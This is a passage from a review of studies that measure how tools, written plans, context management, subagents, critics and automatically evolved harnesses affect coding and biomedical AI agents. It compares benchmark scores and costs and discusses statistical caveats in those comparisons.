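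Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent outperformed an agent using a plain shell by 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. When both agents had the example, the gap was 7 points.

### Four newer models with and without the tools

Models have since had much more training on agent tasks, so the tools may no longer help as they did in 2024. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple coding loop and varied its tools, planning and context management (how the harness shortens old material as the context fills up). They tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 128 billion.

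The agents tried to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and complete the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which take place entirely at a Linux command line. For each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers tried five context strategies at four context sizes, then removed planning and the special tools in two further settings. That makes 22 settings per combination, or 176 in all.

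The full tool set has a shell, three tools for reading, writing and editing files, three for listing and searching them, and one for fetching web pages. In the bash-only version, the agent keeps only the shell and the tools for planning and context management. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, bash-only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash-only |
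|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

Without the file tools, the smallest Nemotron solved fewer than half as many tasks. The largest Nemotron did slightly better without them, and its cost on SWE-bench fell by about half. Mistral's score fell 23 points on SWE-bench but rose almost 7 on Terminal-Bench.

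Each agent attempted each task once, so the smaller differences need caution. In the researchers' paired tests, the changes for the 30B model, the 550B model and Mistral on SWE-bench were larger than chance would readily explain. On Terminal-Bench, this was true only of the 30B model's drop. Mistral gained a net six tasks there, so it may not be better with a shell alone. But it clearly avoided the 23-point drop it had on SWE-bench, which would have left it with about 12 successes on Terminal-Bench instead of 39.

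The difference in tasks probably explains the contrast. With every tool available, Mistral used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, compared with 40% on SWE-bench. The ablation therefore removed much less of what it normally did on Terminal-Bench.

### Calling tools that no longer existed

On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the 30B model's bash-only runs ended after it tried to call tools that the harness no longer offered, so clumsy shell commands weren't the main cause of its failures. The average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. According to Fan and colleagues, the model fell back on tool calls it had learned in training instead of using a shell command to do the same thing.

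About 59 of the 89 runs ended with a call to a missing tool, so the ablation partly measured a mismatch between the model's habits and the new interface. The model solved three tasks in total. If all three came from the other 30 runs, its success rate in those runs was 10%, not far below the 13.5% with every tool. Missing-tool calls could therefore account for most of the drop, although the numbers are tiny and those 30 runs may have been easier.

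*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found similar habits when researchers changed the tools available to trained models. A model trained to imitate examples tended to keep calling the old tool, while one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, sometimes switched to the new one.

This fits what Nvidia has published about the Nemotron models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the 30B model learned to fix bugs by imitating a larger model's runs in three harnesses, including the bash-only mini-SWE-agent, so it had some training with bash alone. The reinforcement learning tasks that Nvidia lists for it don't include fixing bugs in real projects. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the 120B model had reinforcement learning on real bug reports, with tools in several formats, which may be why it did much better than the 30B model when the tools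 changed.

Giving an agent an unfamiliar tool can hurt its performance, just as removing a tool can. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) replaced ordinary shell edits with a single patch tool and trained the model to use it. The model averaged 48.6% success across four kinds of task, compared with 54.4% for a model trained with the shell. Even after training, 11.7% of the patch-tool model's responses were in a form the harness couldn't parse.

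To separate the effect of habit from the value of the tools, the harness could accept the old calls and silently translate them into shell commands, without the real tools' extra checks and formatting. If the 30B model recovered, its problem was the names and formats of the calls; otherwise, the tools themselves were helping.

### What else disappeared with the tools

Removing the tools also removed several safeguards. With the full set, the harness blocks changes to files the agent hasn't read, tracks edits, and checks Python files for errors after each edit. None of this happens when the agent edits files through the shell. The instructions also changed to suit the available tools. Fan and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of the whole interface, not of the number of tools.

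The linter in SWE-agent added 3 points, so losing this automatic check could matter. But the check runs only after an edit, and many bash-only runs never made one. The researchers had a language model label every step of every run, and human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels they reviewed. The last column below uses those labels to estimate the success rate among runs that edited the project's code.

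| Model on SWE-bench | Runs with no edit | Success among runs with an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, all tools | 27.8% | about 35% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, bash-only | 75.4% | about 40% |
| Mistral, all tools | 1.2% | about 69% |
| Mistral, bash-only | 32.8% | about 67% |

Once they had started editing, both models did about as well through the shell as with the file tools. If worse edits were the main problem, the last column should have fallen sharply. The bugs they started editing may have been easier, which would hide some harm from the missing checks. Still, most of the harm happened before editing began. Among Mistral's failed runs, the share that never reached the right file rose from 16% to 41%.

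It's less clear why Mistral stopped so early. The 66% figure for missing-tool calls covers only the 30B model on Terminal-Bench, and Mistral had no comparable collapse there. Tallying the last action in each of Mistral's unfinished SWE-bench runs would help settle whether it also called missing tools.

### Fewer and larger commands

The special tools seem to have made the 550B model break its work into unnecessarily small pieces. A single shell command can search for a function, print it and run its tests, which takes several calls with the special tools. On SWE-bench, the bash-only version averaged 67 calls per task instead of 98. It returned to already-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6, and its largest edit was typically 54 lines instead of 18.

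Cutting steps reduces cost more than proportionally, because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds a similar amount of text, the total text read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run with 32% fewer steps would then read a little less than half as much text, a reduction close to the cost saving on SWE-bench. The match is partly luck, because this harness also shortens old material, which the estimate ignores.

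The shell-only result of 69.4% is close to the 70.7% that Nvidia's own report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives for this model on the same benchmark.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, looked for effects that an average success rate might miss. They gave three models ten attempts at each of 65 bugs, with either a shell alone or a shell plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing. The shell could already do everything the tools did, and average success was similar with or without them. But Qwen3-Coder 30B, the weakest of the three models, was more consistent with the tools. Its pass^9 (nine successes in nine attempts) rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 25.2% to 28.3%.

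Judging from the logs, the file tools seem to have helped Qwen3-Coder by reducing its errors. With only a shell, it made about one malformed command and 1.6 broken edits per run, compared with almost no malformed commands and 0.2 broken edits with the tools. The stronger models rarely made these mistakes even with only a shell, and the tools increased their token use.

Qwen3-Coder has the same number of parameters as the smallest Nemotron, but its average success didn't collapse when it had only a shell. Although the tasks and harnesses differed, this is another reason to think the Nemotron's collapse was due to its training rather than its size.

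### Removing the written plan

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model writes its own plan, so the plan can't contain the kind of inside information that may have helped the Retail agents. On its first turn, the model must break the task into steps. The harness then shows the current list before every later turn, and the model marks each step as pending, in progress or complete. In the condition without planning, the model gets no list, reminders or planning tool, but it can still think ahead in its ordinary reasoning.

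These are the results on SWE-bench, with every other part of the harness in place:

| Model | Success with plan | Success without | Cost with plan | Cost without | Typical turns with plan | Typical turns without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 | 40 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 | 33 | 27 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 | 74 | 108 |
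| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 | 53 | 68 |

Without a plan, the 30B model usually stopped almost at once. In 58% of its runs, it was still searching for the relevant code when it stopped, compared with 10% when it had a plan. The share of runs with no edit rose from 28% to 69%. Among runs with an edit, about 43% succeeded, no worse than with the plan. The plan kept the model working long enough to attempt a repair, but there's little sign that it led to better repairs.

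The two strongest models instead kept working when they had no plan, and spent most of the extra turns testing code they had already fixed. For the 550B model, the extra work cost about $490 over the whole benchmark. It solved ten more bugs without a plan, but that difference could easily be chance. With a plan, the model may have stopped sooner because it had completed its checklist.

On Terminal-Bench, removing the written plan changed each model's success rate by at most five points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Costs rose by 67% for Mistral and 4% for the 550B model.

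If the plan mainly affects when the model stops, a generic list might work nearly as well. To test this, a sham control could show every agent the same list, with items such as "find the code" and "run the tests", and update it in the same way as a real plan. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a tool for writing down free-form thoughts had little effect. That tool had no reminders or list of unfinished steps, which may be the useful parts of a plan, but the models were also different.

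### Old outputs and small context windows

A coding agent reads a great deal, and its context window eventually fills up. Fan and colleagues compared five ways of handling this:

- do nothing, so that the run ends when the window is full;
- replace old tool outputs with a short note saying what was removed;
- do the same, but store the originals and give the model a tool to recall them;
- have the model summarise older parts of the conversation;
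- combine all of these, removing old outputs first and summarising only if that isn't enough.

The last four had similar success rates. The table shows their average advantage over doing nothing, in percentage points, across the four models.

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
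| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Context management produced large gains because it kept runs from running out of room. Without it, 79% of SWE-bench runs with the smallest window ended this way, most of them while the agent was still looking for the bug, compared with 9% with the largest window. The researchers found little other change in how the agents worked. The combined strategy cost the least on average at every window size, because removing old outputs costs nothing and often made a summary unnecessary.

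Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern with another harness and Qwen3.6 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Shortening old outputs and interrupting repetitive behaviour raised success by 17.2 points with a context window of about 20,000 tokens and by 6.5 points with about 43,000. With 262,000 tokens, success was effectively unchanged (0.6 points lower). Lewis tested these changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shortening outputs. With the smallest window, agents with the changes also took twice as many turns, because the others kept running out of context.

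Storing the original outputs brought no further benefit. In 32 comparisons between removing outputs permanently and making them recoverable, the recoverable version did better in 15, worse in 14 and the same in 3. Its average success was 0.36 points lower. Agents never used the recall tool in 36 of the 64 settings where it was available. Even with the smallest window, they used it only about once every two tasks. The 30B model on Terminal-Bench used it most, more than four times per task, and did 3.4 points worse than with permanent removal.

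This count shows whether the agent uses what the harness stores, which was left open for Voyager's skill library. Here the agent mostly didn't, but it could open the file again or rerun the command instead, as the recall tool's own description suggested. The result therefore doesn't mean that old outputs are useless. A fairer test would store information that the agent can't easily get back, such as the log of a test that takes hours to run.

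### How a part's value changes with the model

We can compare each part's contribution within one family by looking at the three Nemotron models. These are the gains on SWE-bench from having each part, rounded to whole points. The context rows are averages over the four strategies.

| Part | 30B | 120B | 550B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File, search and web tools | 15 | 2 | −4 |
| Written plan | 12 | −3 | −2 |
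| Context management, 32,000-token window | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The first two rows support the idea that stronger models need less help, as Anthropic found when a newer Claude no longer needed its work divided into sprints. Context management is an exception, because a stronger model loses more when the harness cuts its work short. With the smallest window and no management, the 550B model's runs ended before it could fix many of the bugs it was capable of fixing. It fixed only 6.4%, compared with 9.4% for the 30B model.

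The columns don't show the effect of size alone, since the models also had different training. As a counterexample, Mistral fixed more bugs than the largest Nemotron when it had every tool, but lost 23 points without them. Its overall success rate didn't show how much it depended on the tools.

The point at which tools stop helping will also move as training improves. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 71.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for a newer model with 120 billion parameters. The older model of that size scored 44.0% and 28.1% in Fan and colleagues' harness. The harnesses were different, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the new training. But a team that chose its tools by parameter count would treat the two models as the same. It would do better to rerun the bash-only ablation on the model it plans to use.

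## Coding agents: adding parts to a bare agent

Fan and colleagues removed parts from a well-equipped coding agent. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started with mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, and added one component at a time. Their tasks were also much larger than fixing a single bug.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets a working copy of one program and its documentation. It can run the program but can't read its code, and it has no internet access. It must write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, typically about 770 per program, compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

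When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program, so Hu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as their score. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure is useful only for comparisons, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. A gain of 5 points doesn't mean that 5% more of the programs work.

The researchers built five kinds of component:

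- **File tools.** The agent can read, write, edit and find files without typing shell commands.
- **Context compression.** The harness moves very long outputs into files, leaving a short preview, and shortens older messages if the history grows too long.
- **Planning.** The model keeps a to-do list of up to ten items, and the harness reminds it to update the list.
- **Skills.** The prompt lists six guides, on subjects such as diagnosing build errors, and the model opens one when it needs it.
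- **Subagents.** The main agent can hand part of the job to a separate run of the model, which starts with an empty history and returns a report.

One set of subagents is general and covers the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements, writing code and repairing defects. The other set is specific to this benchmark. One of its subagents studies how the original program behaves, another runs the same inputs through both programs and compares the outputs (differential testing), and a third reviews the work before the agent submits it.

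This table shows the change in score, in percentage points, across all 200 tasks. NanoHarness is the researchers' name for the version with everything added.

| Added to the bare agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting score) | 42.88% | 45.14% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Everything (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |

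Planning and skills gave smaller gains, and the general subagents lowered both models' scores.

The general subagents come close to being a sham control. With DeepSeek, they increased tool calls by 83% and the text the model read by 52%. The task-specific subagents increased tool calls by 73% and reduced the text read by 10%, but only the task-specific subagents raised the score. Extra activity alone therefore can't explain the gain. The gain may not carry over to other work, because differential testing here can use the original program as an external verifier, and someone fixing a bug or building a new product usually doesn't have such a verifier.

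### Why the gains don't add up

For Qwen, the full set of additions gained 7.37 points, less than the 10.48-point sum of the two best additions. This shortfall isn't good evidence that the two overlap, because the full set also includes context compression, which lowered the score by 4.86 points by itself. The three figures sum to 5.62 points, which is less than the full set gained. For DeepSeek, the same sum is 4.15 points, and the full set gained 6.21.

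It would be useful to rerun NanoHarness without compression. The full set of parts scored only 1.46 points higher than the task-specific subagents alone with Qwen, and 1.75 points higher with DeepSeek. An agent with just those subagents and the file tools might do as well or better.

Hu and colleagues suggest that compression hurt because it discarded requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. The runs also became much shorter, falling from 104 steps to 62 for Qwen and from 142 to 54 for DeepSeek, so the agents may have stopped too soon. Fan and colleagues found that compression helped when runs would otherwise run out of room, but the bare Qwen agent read only about 38,000 tokens per step, far below the compression budget of 350,000. Most runs probably never needed a summary, so the shortened outputs are a more likely cause of the harm than the summaries.

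Chance is harder to rule out, because the researchers report one score per setting and no repeat runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's choices repeatable. Hu's team also used temperature 0. ProgramBench has fewer tasks but gives partial credit, so its scores may vary more or less than those on SWE-bench Verified. The small gains from planning could easily be due to chance. The larger effects are more believable because they appeared in both models.

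### Too much probing and too little

The agent has to try the original program with different inputs to find out how it behaves. After reading failed and low-scoring runs, Hu and colleagues concluded that the bare agent often did this badly. Sometimes it tried so many minor variations that it used up its budget before covering the main functions. At other times it treated a few inputs as enough to understand the program and tested its own version only lightly.

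Their examples are jq, which processes data files, and calcurse, a calendar for the terminal.

| Program | Bare agent | NanoHarness |
|---|---|---|
| jq | 133 probes, 25% of tests passed | 43 probes, 68% passed |
| calcurse | 3 probes, 62% passed | 45 probes, 75% passed |

These two programs account for less than 0.3 points of the average gain, so they are only illustrations. More broadly, Qwen had fewer runs with very many or very few probes when it had the task-specific subagents. An experiment could test whether this caused the gain by giving the bare agent a simple rule, such as making 40 varied probes before writing any code. If the rule produced most of the improvement, the agent wouldn't need subagents to get it.

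To save money, the researchers allowed 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. Over-probing does more damage when steps are scarce, so the lower limit may have exaggerated the benefit of curbing it. But the limit could also have reduced NanoHarness's performance, since its DeepSeek runs averaged 204 steps and some probably reached 300.

### Which models benefit from a complex harness?

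The researchers also compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of varying strength. On 300 bugs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without.

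The pattern was different for writing whole programs. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, and it didn't help weaker models more. On all 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.80 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.34. Results on a third benchmark, with 54 practical jobs that require using existing code, also favoured the stronger models.

Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which strong models can manage without help and may have practised in training. On a large, open-ended job, a model can use a complex harness in more ways, but only if it is good enough to exploit them. Using the harness more doesn't guarantee a larger benefit. On the bug-repair tasks, the strongest Qwen model made 72 tool calls per task in OpenCode, compared with 40 for the weakest, but gained less from OpenCode.

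The choice of tasks may have exaggerated the contrast. The 70-task sample had 29 hard tasks, the same number that *SpecFirst* (2026) gives for the entire benchmark. Hard tasks therefore made up 41% of the sample but only about 15% of the full set. If a weak model fails most of a program's tests with either harness, the comparison can't show much benefit.

### Letting an agent design the additions

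Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, also started from a bash-only agent, but had other agents improve it. The agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. A second agent then analysed the runs, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that hadn't worked. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate with GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

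To see where the gain came from, the researchers added each new part on its own to the original bare agent.

| Part added alone | What it contained | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A shell that also displays hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | Code that forces a final check before finishing | 71.9% | +2.2 |
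| System prompt | 79 lines of standing instructions | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Of the 89 tasks, adding memory solved the equivalent of five more, and adding the prompt solved two fewer. Lin and colleagues point out that the three gains sum to 11.1 points, well above the full version's 7.3, and suggest that memory, middleware and the prompt all push the agent to repeat the same final checks. Including the prompt's loss lowers the sum to 8.8, which leaves a gap of little more than one task. Their explanation is better supported by the 30 hard tasks, where the agent solved 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% in the full version, but that difference is only three tasks.

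The agents also tuned the harness on the same tasks used to score it, so these gains may partly reflect fitting it to those tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on a revised version of the benchmark, using 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. They also switched off a component that looked for ideas in outside sources. Across three models, average success on the final test was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

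There is some evidence that the original harness was useful more widely. It raised the success rates of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, although these gains were on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

### Removing parts from a finished harness

In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test on another automatically improved harness. Their system adapts the harness to each task. Gemini 3.5 Flash attempts the task, then Claude Opus 4.8 reads the record of the attempt and writes several edited versions of the harness. Gemini tries these on the same task, and Claude combines the changes that seem to have helped, though neither model sees the score.

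The researchers tested the system on 100 coding, web and office tasks and scored it by the share of checks it passed. They then removed one group of parts at a time from the improved harnesses.

| Harness | Code | Web | Office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 69.9 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Improved | 80.8 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 80.8 |
| Improved, without prompt changes | 78.8 | 76.0 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
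| Improved, without scripts | 79.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Improved, without skills | 77.2 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 75.5 |

Removing the skills lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts by 3.7 and removing the prompt changes by 1.5. These losses sum to 10.5 points, more than the total improvement of 8.4, as one would expect if some parts rely on others.

Claude's instructions encouraged this kind of reliance by telling it to mention each skill in the standing prompt and to include any script that a skill used. Gemini may never open a skill that would have helped if the prompt changes are missing, and removing the scripts may leave a skill with instructions to run a file that no longer exists.

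### Co-adaptation

Parts are co-adapted when someone has tuned them to work together, so removing one leaves the others set up to work with a part that is missing. Suppose a coding agent scores 80%, and deleting its stored notes lowers the score to 70%, partly because the prompt still tells it to consult them. The developers then rewrite the prompt and improve the search tool, which raises the score to 77%. Without the notes, the agent loses 10 points if nothing else changes, but only 3 after the redesign.

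In symbols, let H be the harness tuned with every part, and let H′ be the best harness that the developers can build without part i. The two losses are

dependence in this build = S(H) − S(H without i)

loss after redesign = S(H) − S(H′)

If developers remove a part and retune the others perfectly, the agent can't lose more performance than it would without retuning, because they could always leave the other parts as they were. In practice, tuning can fail, as it did on the separate test tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues state that they didn't rerun the improvement process after removing a part, so their test measures the loss without retuning and doesn't show how well the system could have compensated.

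Tests that add a part tend to have the opposite bias. A new part may look worse than it should because nobody has adjusted the rest of the harness to suit it. Lin and colleagues say that whether an agent can follow the instructions in their evolved prompt depends on the other three parts. The 2.3-point loss therefore doesn't show that the prompt was harmful in the full harness, or that a prompt written for the bare agent would fail. Similarly, the loss from context compression in NanoHarness applies only to one design with one set of thresholds.

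*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a clear case of one part depending on another in an automatically improved harness for a small model. Adding a ledger alone had no detectable effect, but adding a ledger and a file of lessons together raised the score on new tasks by 0.092. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes code and written guidance separately, then merges them, to limit interference between edits.

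Fewer studies report results from rerunning the tuning. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a program that searches for better harnesses using a library of ready-made components. When the researchers removed the library and ran the search again, the average score fell only from 65.03 to 63.39, still 8.63 points above the unimproved agent. The search could evidently find most of the improvement without the library. However, this experiment removed a resource for building the harness, not a part of the finished agent.

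Retuning takes 32 hours per attempt, so doing it after removing each of the four parts in Lin's harness would take another 128 hours, plus the final tests. Retuning isn't needed if a team only wants to know how much performance would drop if its notes database suddenly went offline. To decide whether to include the database in its next version, the team needs to measure the drop after a redesign, with the same tuning budget for both versions and new tasks for the final comparison.

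## Scientific agents: domain tools, document retrieval and critics

Unlike a coding agent, which can fall back on the shell, a scientific agent often has no substitute for a missing tool, because it can't deduce a measurement that exists only in a database. Its tools may also run in a fixed order, so that removing one disables the rest. Either situation can cause a very large drop in performance in an ablation, but in the second, the drop also reflects the loss of the tools that depended on the removed one.

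### Chemists and a model disagree about ChemCrow

ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent released in 2023, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools (Bran, Cox and colleagues, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2024). Some search the literature or look up a molecule's structure and price. Others predict the product of a reaction, plan a synthesis, or send the plan to a robotic laboratory. The agent used them to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts.

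The researchers compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, and four expert chemists graded the answers. To hide which system had written each answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had ChemCrow's output rewritten in the style of an ordinary chatbot. The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. They scored about equally on quality of reasoning, as one would expect since both use the same model. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on memorized knowledge. ChemCrow's instructions to prefer its tools to its own knowledge may have held it back on those tasks.

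Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and the grader rated GPT-4 without tools above ChemCrow. An earlier version of the paper (Bran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a catalyst that ChemCrow proposed to make in a single step. GPT-4 alone proposed a long route that included unnecessary steps and didn't lead to the right molecule. The grader gave the flawed route the higher mark, with the comment that it "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". If the researchers had used only this grader, they would have concluded that the chemistry tools made GPT-4 worse.

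The tools didn't stop GPT-4 from misreading their output. In five runs of one task, the reaction predictor returned the correct products every time, but in two of those runs GPT-4 misread one of the products and explained the wrong reaction. The comparison removed all 18 tools at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Taking away the data and the tools together

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to current models, with an objective scorer. It uses 25 questions from biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The agent has to find the public data, download it, analyse it and report an estimate. It passes if its main estimate falls within the 95% confidence interval in the published paper. For findings reported only as an association, it must match the direction and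 statistical significance.

Each model attempted every task three times with data and tools, and three times with only the question and the answer format.

| Model | Question only | With data and tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 |
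| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

The average gain of 47 points combines the effects of the data, the shell, Python, the literature search and up to 300 turns of work, because the reduced version has only the model's prior knowledge. An agent with the literature search but no data might find earlier studies of the same question and make a much better guess. An agent with the data files already in its folder might do as well as the full version without any search. Testing these two versions would show how much of the gain came from finding the data and how much from analysing it.

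The selection of questions also affects the size of the gap. Before choosing the tasks, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the questions from 2,131 candidate papers, without any data. When a paper had found an effect, the model predicted its direction and significance 83% of the time. When a paper had found no effect, the model was right only 16% of the time, because it usually predicted one. They then gave lower priority to findings the model had predicted. This makes the benchmark a better test of data analysis, but it probably lowers the question-only scores and makes the gap larger than for a typical study.

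Some failures had little to do with the analysis. GLM 5.3 correctly estimated the relationship between magnesium and depression and concluded in its written report that the association was not significant, but it failed because it entered "negative" in the answer form. In another task, GPT-6 Luna couldn't get a table from a government database, so it declined to give an estimate. In the question-only version it had to guess, which gave it a chance of passing.

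### Choosing from more than 300 resources

Biomni is a biomedical agent with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Before it plans an analysis, a language model reads the question and selects the resources that seem relevant. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested Biomni with and without this selector. Without it, the agent still has every tool but has to find the right ones in a much longer list.

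The questions come from recent papers in single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. For example, an agent might have to work out how immune signals change in ageing muscle. GPT-4o breaks the agent's answer and the published answer into facts, compares them, and gives a score from 1 to 5. This is an advantage over ChemCrow's model grader, which had no correct answer to compare with. Eleven biologists also graded some of the answers, and their most common score was within one point of GPT-4o's for 23 of the 25 answers they graded.

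For the selector test, the researchers used 12 questions that require specialised tools and ran each version three times.

| Model | With selector | Without selector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.15 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.92 | 1.80 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap of 0.59 is larger than the variation between runs. But across 12 questions it amounts to only about 7 points, and two questions that rose from 1 to 5 could account for all of it. We can be fairly confident that the selector helped on these questions, but much less so that it would help on another dozen. Qwen's gap is about as large as the variation between its runs. Both models still scored only about 2 out of 5 with the selector, so choosing the right tools was far from their only problem.

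### A critic after the plan or at the end

Panigrahi and colleagues also added a critic to Biomni, which normally has none. In one version, the critic comments on the first plan. In the other, it reviews the analysis when the agent is ready to stop, and can send it back to do missing work. These are the average scores on 50 questions over three runs:

| Model | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
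|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

The early critic lowered both models' scores. At that stage the agent hasn't looked at the data, so the critic has only the plan to judge. The late critic can see the analysis results, but it helped only GPT-OSS-120B. In the run the researchers examined in detail, 16 of that model's answers improved by more than half a point and 9 got worse by as much. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in four. The three-run averages are stronger evidence that the late critic helped, though no version without a critic had the same extra time to work.

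The researchers then sorted the questions by their original scores and concluded that the late critic mainly helps weak answers. With Qwen, answers that had scored above 4 fell from an average of 4.67 to 3.64, while those at 2 or below rose from 1.20 to 1.48. Some of this would happen without any critic. Very high scores in one run are probably due partly to good luck, and very low ones partly to bad luck, so both tend to move towards the middle in the next run. The researchers could measure this effect by sorting the questions in the same way and rerunning the agent unchanged. The effect can't explain all of GPT-OSS-120B's improvement, because that model's strong and middling answers also improved on average.

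*Evaluating System Design Choices in Biomedical AI Agents* (2026) varies the selector and the critic together. It tests Biomni in six settings with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 data-analysis tasks. GPT-4.1 with the selector and a critic at the end scored highest, at 60%. The same combination worked best for GPT-OSS-120B, which is mildly encouraging, but the study describes its evidence as preliminary.

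Fifty tasks can reveal only large differences. A score of 60% has a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. Even a paired comparison of two settings could miss a modest gain. If one setting succeeds where the other fails on 10 tasks, and those tasks split 8 to 2, the success rates differ by 12 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The split would have to be 9 to 1, a 16-point difference, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

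Picking the best of several settings also tends to overstate how well it performs. If six settings each had a 50% chance on every task, the highest of their scores would average about 59%. The winning setting should therefore be tested again on new tasks.

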